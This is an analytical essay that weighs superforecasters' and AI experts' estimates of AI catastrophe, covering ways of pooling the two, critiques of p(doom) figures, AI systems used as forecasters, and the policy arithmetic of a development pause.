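If lack of time kept superforecasters from understanding the arguments, the gap should be smaller on subjects they already knew. They had years of practice with questions about governments and wars, and the gap is much smaller on nuclear catastrophe than on AI catastrophe. The sevenfold gap on nuclear extinction fits this explanation less well, unless superforecasters knew much less about nuclear winter than about nuclear war.

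Reliance on base rates fits the overall pattern best. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while specialists thought an AI catastrophe more likely. There have been great-power wars and nuclear near misses, but no AI system has yet killed a significant share of humanity. However, choosing different base rates doesn't always produce a large gap between the two groups. Nuclear forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten or more over which past events to count, yet the groups' medians for nuclear catastrophe differed only by a factor of two. Base rates can explain the gap on AI only if experts and superforecasters systematically chose different ones or gave them different weight.

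## Whose estimate deserves more weight

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety can't wait for researchers to explain the gap. It can use the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3%, a combination of the two, or neither.

### The case for the superforecasters

In his study of science funding, Clancy had to choose between the two groups' forecasts about engineered pathogens, and he gave the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. He says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments himself. Most of his reasons for favoring the superforecasters would apply to AI as well.

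One argument for giving more weight to the superforecasters' lower estimates is that participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, saw less risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is weak support, because people with low estimates can score well on such questions without any skill.

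Clancy also noticed that people who worried about one risk worried about unrelated ones. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI doesn't make asteroids more likely, so he infers that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the first is more likely, because pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, but he can't see why people who are too optimistic about catastrophe would do well in forecasting tournaments, where misplaced optimism lowers scores.

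Forecasting tournaments only correct optimism about things that happen fairly often. Suppose a forecaster gives a one in a million chance to events that really have a one in a thousand chance. After 100 such questions, there is still about a 90% chance that none of the events has happened, so her error hasn't shown.

Clancy's last reason is the experts' track record, though he admits the evidence is scant. He cites Rhys (2023), who asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters' ranges contained the answer more often. Clancy also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their estimates implied 2.75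 attacks, and there was apparently one. That hardly counts against them, because if attacks are independent and the true expected number is 2.75, one or none will happen about a quarter of the time.

The superforecasters' record is much better, but it covers short periods. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In 2022, the year 2100 was almost a hundred times as far away as 300 days. The common claim that superforecasters beat specialists is also less well supported than it sounds. In the comparison people usually cite, an algorithm combined the superforecasters' answers, while the experts traded on a prediction market with few participants. When both groups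 used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

Other forecasters with good records have given higher numbers. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2022 the crowd on Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, about three times the XPT superforecasters' figure, and that the crowd's estimate had risen to 15% a year later. Scott Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks. Even so, anyone who wants to defer to good forecasters has to choose which ones.

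### The case for the AI experts

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained why someone might prefer the experts. Superforecasters proved themselves on ordinary questions in ordinary times, but if AI is now changing the world very quickly, only people at the frontier may know enough to say where it is going.

Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, said she would have expected to trust the superforecasters. Then she saw that their estimates were lower than her own, which made her want to put more weight on the experts. She was rightly suspicious of this reaction, because someone who chooses which group to trust after seeing their estimates is mostly relying on her own opinion.

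The strongest evidence for the experts is that AI progress surprised them less. They gave the four AI outcomes in the XPT's accuracy report about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. If we treat that ratio as a single piece of evidence about whom to trust on AI in general, it would cut Clancy's odds in favor of the superforecasters from 3:1 to 1.2:1. This calculation is generous to the experts, because skill at predicting test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting whether armies and governments could contain a dangerous system.

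Economic growth would be a better test. Karger said AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Such growth would favour the experts' view of how much AI changes the world by about ten to one, though it wouldn't show that the change is deadly.

The case for trusting the experts is weaker if worried people select themselves into the field or if experts share the same mistakes. Hanania makes the more basic objection that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but here there is none, since estimates run from about 0.1% to 100%. Someone who adopts 3% because the experts say so is adopting the middle estimate, which most of the experts would reject.

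### Combining the two figures

There are two common ways to pool the estimates. The simpler is the arithmetic mean:

(3% + 0.38%)/2 = 1.69%

The other is the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root:

√(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109

Odds of 0.0109 are a probability of about 1.1%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one group has the right probability but doesn't know which. If each group is equally likely to be right, the overall probability of extinction is the average of the two estimates, just as a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed has a 75% chance of landing heads.

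The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are trying to measure the same thing and that each is off by some factor, as likely to be too high as too low. It also has a useful property when new evidence arrives. If a finding multiplies both groups' odds by five, it multiplies the pooled odds by five too, so it doesn't matter whether one pools before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean the order does matter. Updating the 1.69% gives 7.9%, but updating the two groups separately and then averaging gives 7.6%. (The 7.9% is correct if one group is right, because the finding is also slight evidence that the experts are that group.)

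Neither method requires equal weights.

| Weight on the experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The first row uses Clancy's 3 in 4 confidence in the superforecasters. Even someone that confident should put the risk at 1% if they use the arithmetic mean, nearly three times the superforecasters' figure. The effect is larger for his pathogen forecasts, where the experts' yearly extinction risk was 143 times the superforecasters'. A 25% chance that the experts are right makes the expected risk about 36 times the superforecasters' estimate.

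The arithmetic and geometric means differ most when someone gives an extreme answer. Pooling the experts' 3% with one superforecaster's answer of one in a billion gives 1.5% by the arithmetic mean and about 0.0006% by the geometric mean. The geometric mean gives enormous influence to anyone who answers with a tiny probability, which is a serious drawback because people seem to handle such probabilities badly. For a decision about extinction, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, because the main doubt is about which group to believe.

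Karger doesn't recommend a pooled figure. He objects to the assumption that the true risk must lie between the two groups' estimates. For instance, if people in general can't tell one in a million from 1%, both estimates could be far too high.

The right estimate could lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates even if both groups reasoned perfectly. Suppose both started at 10% and then found separate evidence, which took the experts down to 3% and the superforecasters down to 0.38%. Someone with all the evidence would combine the two reductions and get about 0.1%, lower than either estimate. If both had started at 0.1% and moved up to the same estimates, the combined answer would be about 10.5%. In the XPT, the groups read each other's arguments, so they shared much of their evidence and neither case fits well. But someone who pools only the two final estimates can't tell where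 the groups started or what moved them.

Karger suggests running any calculation with both groups' estimates. If the recommendation stays the same, the choice of group doesn't matter. If it changes, the person making the decision should be uncertain about it. He said the tournament had barely changed his own fairly strong views on these risks.

### How far Scott Alexander moved

Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before the XPT and lowered it to between 20% and 25% afterwards. In log-odds, he moved between a seventh and a quarter of the way to the experts' median, and a smaller fraction of the way to the superforecasters' median.

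He found this uncomfortable because his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts didn't apply to the tournament. The participants had no obvious ulterior motive, and many were very good at probability. He describes two ways of responding. On the "inside view", he would consider that all these people disagreed with him and then report whatever still seemed right. On the "outside view", he would listen to the experts, as he wishes people who deny the moon landing would.

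Alexander was tempted to defer to unnamed experts with unspecified expertise, but he stopped short of deferring completely, mainly because of Peter McCluskey's account of the tournament. McCluskey described the experts' arguments, and Alexander recognised ones he had already heard and thought were bad. Alexander also joked that the experts and superforecasters had refused to defer to each other, so he was only following their example.

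Hearing the arguments is a good reason to defer less if they are the best ones. McCluskey was more worried than most superforecasters and saw only part of the tournament, so his account may not be representative. People also tend to find arguments weak when they dislike the conclusion.

Alexander considered a compromise in which he would act on the outside view but still tell people his inside view. This would help prevent double counting, because if everyone publishes an estimate that already includes everyone else's, later readers will count the same opinions several times.

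### Refusing to use either figure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. They reissued their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in 2026 because talk of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, had become so influential. They argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before making plans.

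In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by appealing to past cases, to a theory or to personal judgment. Past cases work for car insurance, where choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. But nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI. We can't infer from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids, whose paths follow known physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining option is personal judgment, and no one has validated a method for judging this kind of risk.

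Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of basing public policy on these numbers. They argue that a government that stops companies from openly releasing AI models owes an explanation to the people this burdens, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, and that those people can reasonably reject a restriction that rests on somebody's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies using the numbers, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

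Some estimates of AI extinction risk may mean little more than "very unlikely." Karger recalls that when a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and then suggested about 15%. When FRI repeated its public survey after removing the least likely of its example events, several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability still on the list.

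Even an accurate probability may not help much. In the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company couldn't tell from it that people would want laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the extinction risk was exactly 1% couldn't tell from that number what to regulate.

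The usual reply is that nobody can avoid forecasting. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Karger has noticed that people at congressional hearings assume the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big they think it is. Writing down a number at least lets others dispute it.

This reply is right but proves less than it seems to. A decision implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold, so a government that doesn't restrict open models hasn't committed itself to 0.38% or any other exact figure, and writing down a guess doesn't make it more reliable.

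A different weakness of the argument about legitimacy is that it also applies to inaction. Letting companies build a technology that might kill everyone also rests on the disputed belief that the risk is small enough to accept. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz observes that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but says predictions vary so much because "we are clueless".

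### AI systems as a third forecaster

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI systems. For its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), it asks four leading systems to forecast various disasters and takes the median of their answers. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table compares their forecasts of AI catastrophe with those of the human groups.

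| AI catastrophe by | AIRO, 2026 | LEAP experts, 2026 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The AI systems' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times as high as those of LEAP's experts. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two systems' estimates must have been at least 4.5%. The estimates may not be very stable. Harford, writing less than two weeks after the launch, gave the 2050 figure as under 5%.

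FRI's reason for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI systems have become very good at short-run questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, it compared the two on a benchmark that it runs. If that result is right, it creates a problem for anyone who defers to whoever has the best short-run record. The XPT's superforecasters put AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, while AI systems with a similar record on the benchmark put it at about 12%. (Four years of news separate the two forecasts, so the superforecasters might say something higher today.)

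Good Judgment, a forecasting company, disputes this result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that FRI compared new AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave in July 2024, when they were working largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but an old baseline set by forecasters at a partial disadvantage would make the AI systems look better than they are.

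Even real parity wouldn't validate the 12.3%. According to Epoch AI, FRI takes some of ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets and generates the rest from databases on topics like share prices and armed conflicts. These questions resolve soon and have plenty of data behind them. According to Telling the Future, AI forecasters' great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical records, which they can search far faster than people can. Hardly any such records exist for extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity.

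On the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants and found that none had reliably beaten that price, while 442 had done worse. An AI system can therefore score well by staying close to a number that other people worked out. There is no market price for the end of humanity in 2100. The nearest substitute is what people have written about it, and AI systems have been trained on a great deal of that.

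The AIRO figures closely resemble those the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, which have been online for years. The systems may have reached similar figures by reasoning, or they may be repeating a typical published estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that panels of language models give risk estimates close to those of human panels. In one comparison, the models were closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. This makes the models useful for quickly estimating what experts would say, but we would expect the same result if they had learned to imitate experts. If they have, treating AIRO as a third opinion would count the experts' views twice.

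Researchers could test whether AI systems are imitating published estimates by asking them about an invented technology that has the same relevant features as advanced AI, described without the familiar vocabulary. If the systems' estimate dropped sharply, their original estimate was probably based largely on the published numbers.

AIRO's figures could also be too low. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. When each of AIRO's systems assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it thought likely (its own 75th percentile), the estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

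### Where the choice would change a decision

Some decisions are the same whichever group is right. Hadshar reports that both XPT groups usually gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide extra money or researchers among the risks. This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because FRI asked how to divide a fixed budget, not how big the budget should be. Even if the experts' estimate of every risk were exactly eight times the superforecasters', the two groups would have reason to divide it in the same way.

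The share of catastrophic risk to attribute to AI may depend more on the speed of AI progress than on which group one trusts. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Cheap precautions are also worth their cost on either estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the extinction risk. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 240,000 lives in expectation at the experts' 3%, or about $4,000 per life. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save about 30,000 lives, at about $33,000 each. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to prevent a death. Karger suspects that the two groups would agree on many policies of this kind, such as making AI companies liable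 for harm.

The gap can matter even when people agree that a small risk of extinction is too high. One reader of Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for very similar policies, and some skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said that even 1% was too high. But the skeptics' median estimate was 0.12%, so they could consider a 1% risk intolerable without thinking the same of the actual risk.

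The two estimates can lead to different decisions about expensive measures, especially those that delay benefits. For example, a five-year pause in AI development might cut the risk of extinction by a fifth but delay technology that would have prevented one in twenty of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. (Both effects are invented.) The pause would then result in 15 million additional deaths. It would save 48 million lives in expectation on the experts' figure but only six million on the superforecasters', so it would do more good than harm only if the experts' figure were used.

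The pause is worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above 0.94%. With equal weights, both the arithmetic and geometric means of the estimates are above that threshold, though the geometric mean only just. With Clancy's weights, the arithmetic mean is still above it but the geometric mean is below. When the estimates are this close to the threshold, the decision can depend on which mean is used, which is a good reason not to trust the result too much.

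How much we value future people could easily matter more than which forecasters we trust. The calculation ignores everyone who would be born later. If extinction counted as the loss of 20 billion lives instead of eight billion, the superforecasters' figure would justify the pause too. Clancy found something similar for engineered pathogens. Speeding up science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare on the experts' forecasts, or more than 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters'. Someone who values the future above both thresholds will oppose faster science whichever forecasts they use.

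A low forecast is also a poor argument against regulation, as another of Hanania's readers pointed out, because the forecaster may be counting on regulation to keep the risk low. This is plausible, since in LEAP's ninth wave the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments decided not to regulate because the forecast was only 0.38%, they could remove one of the reasons it was so low.

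Choosing a policy requires forecasts of the risk with and without it. The XPT's headline figures don't separate the two. FRI has begun to ask AI systems for forecasts under different policies. But Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.
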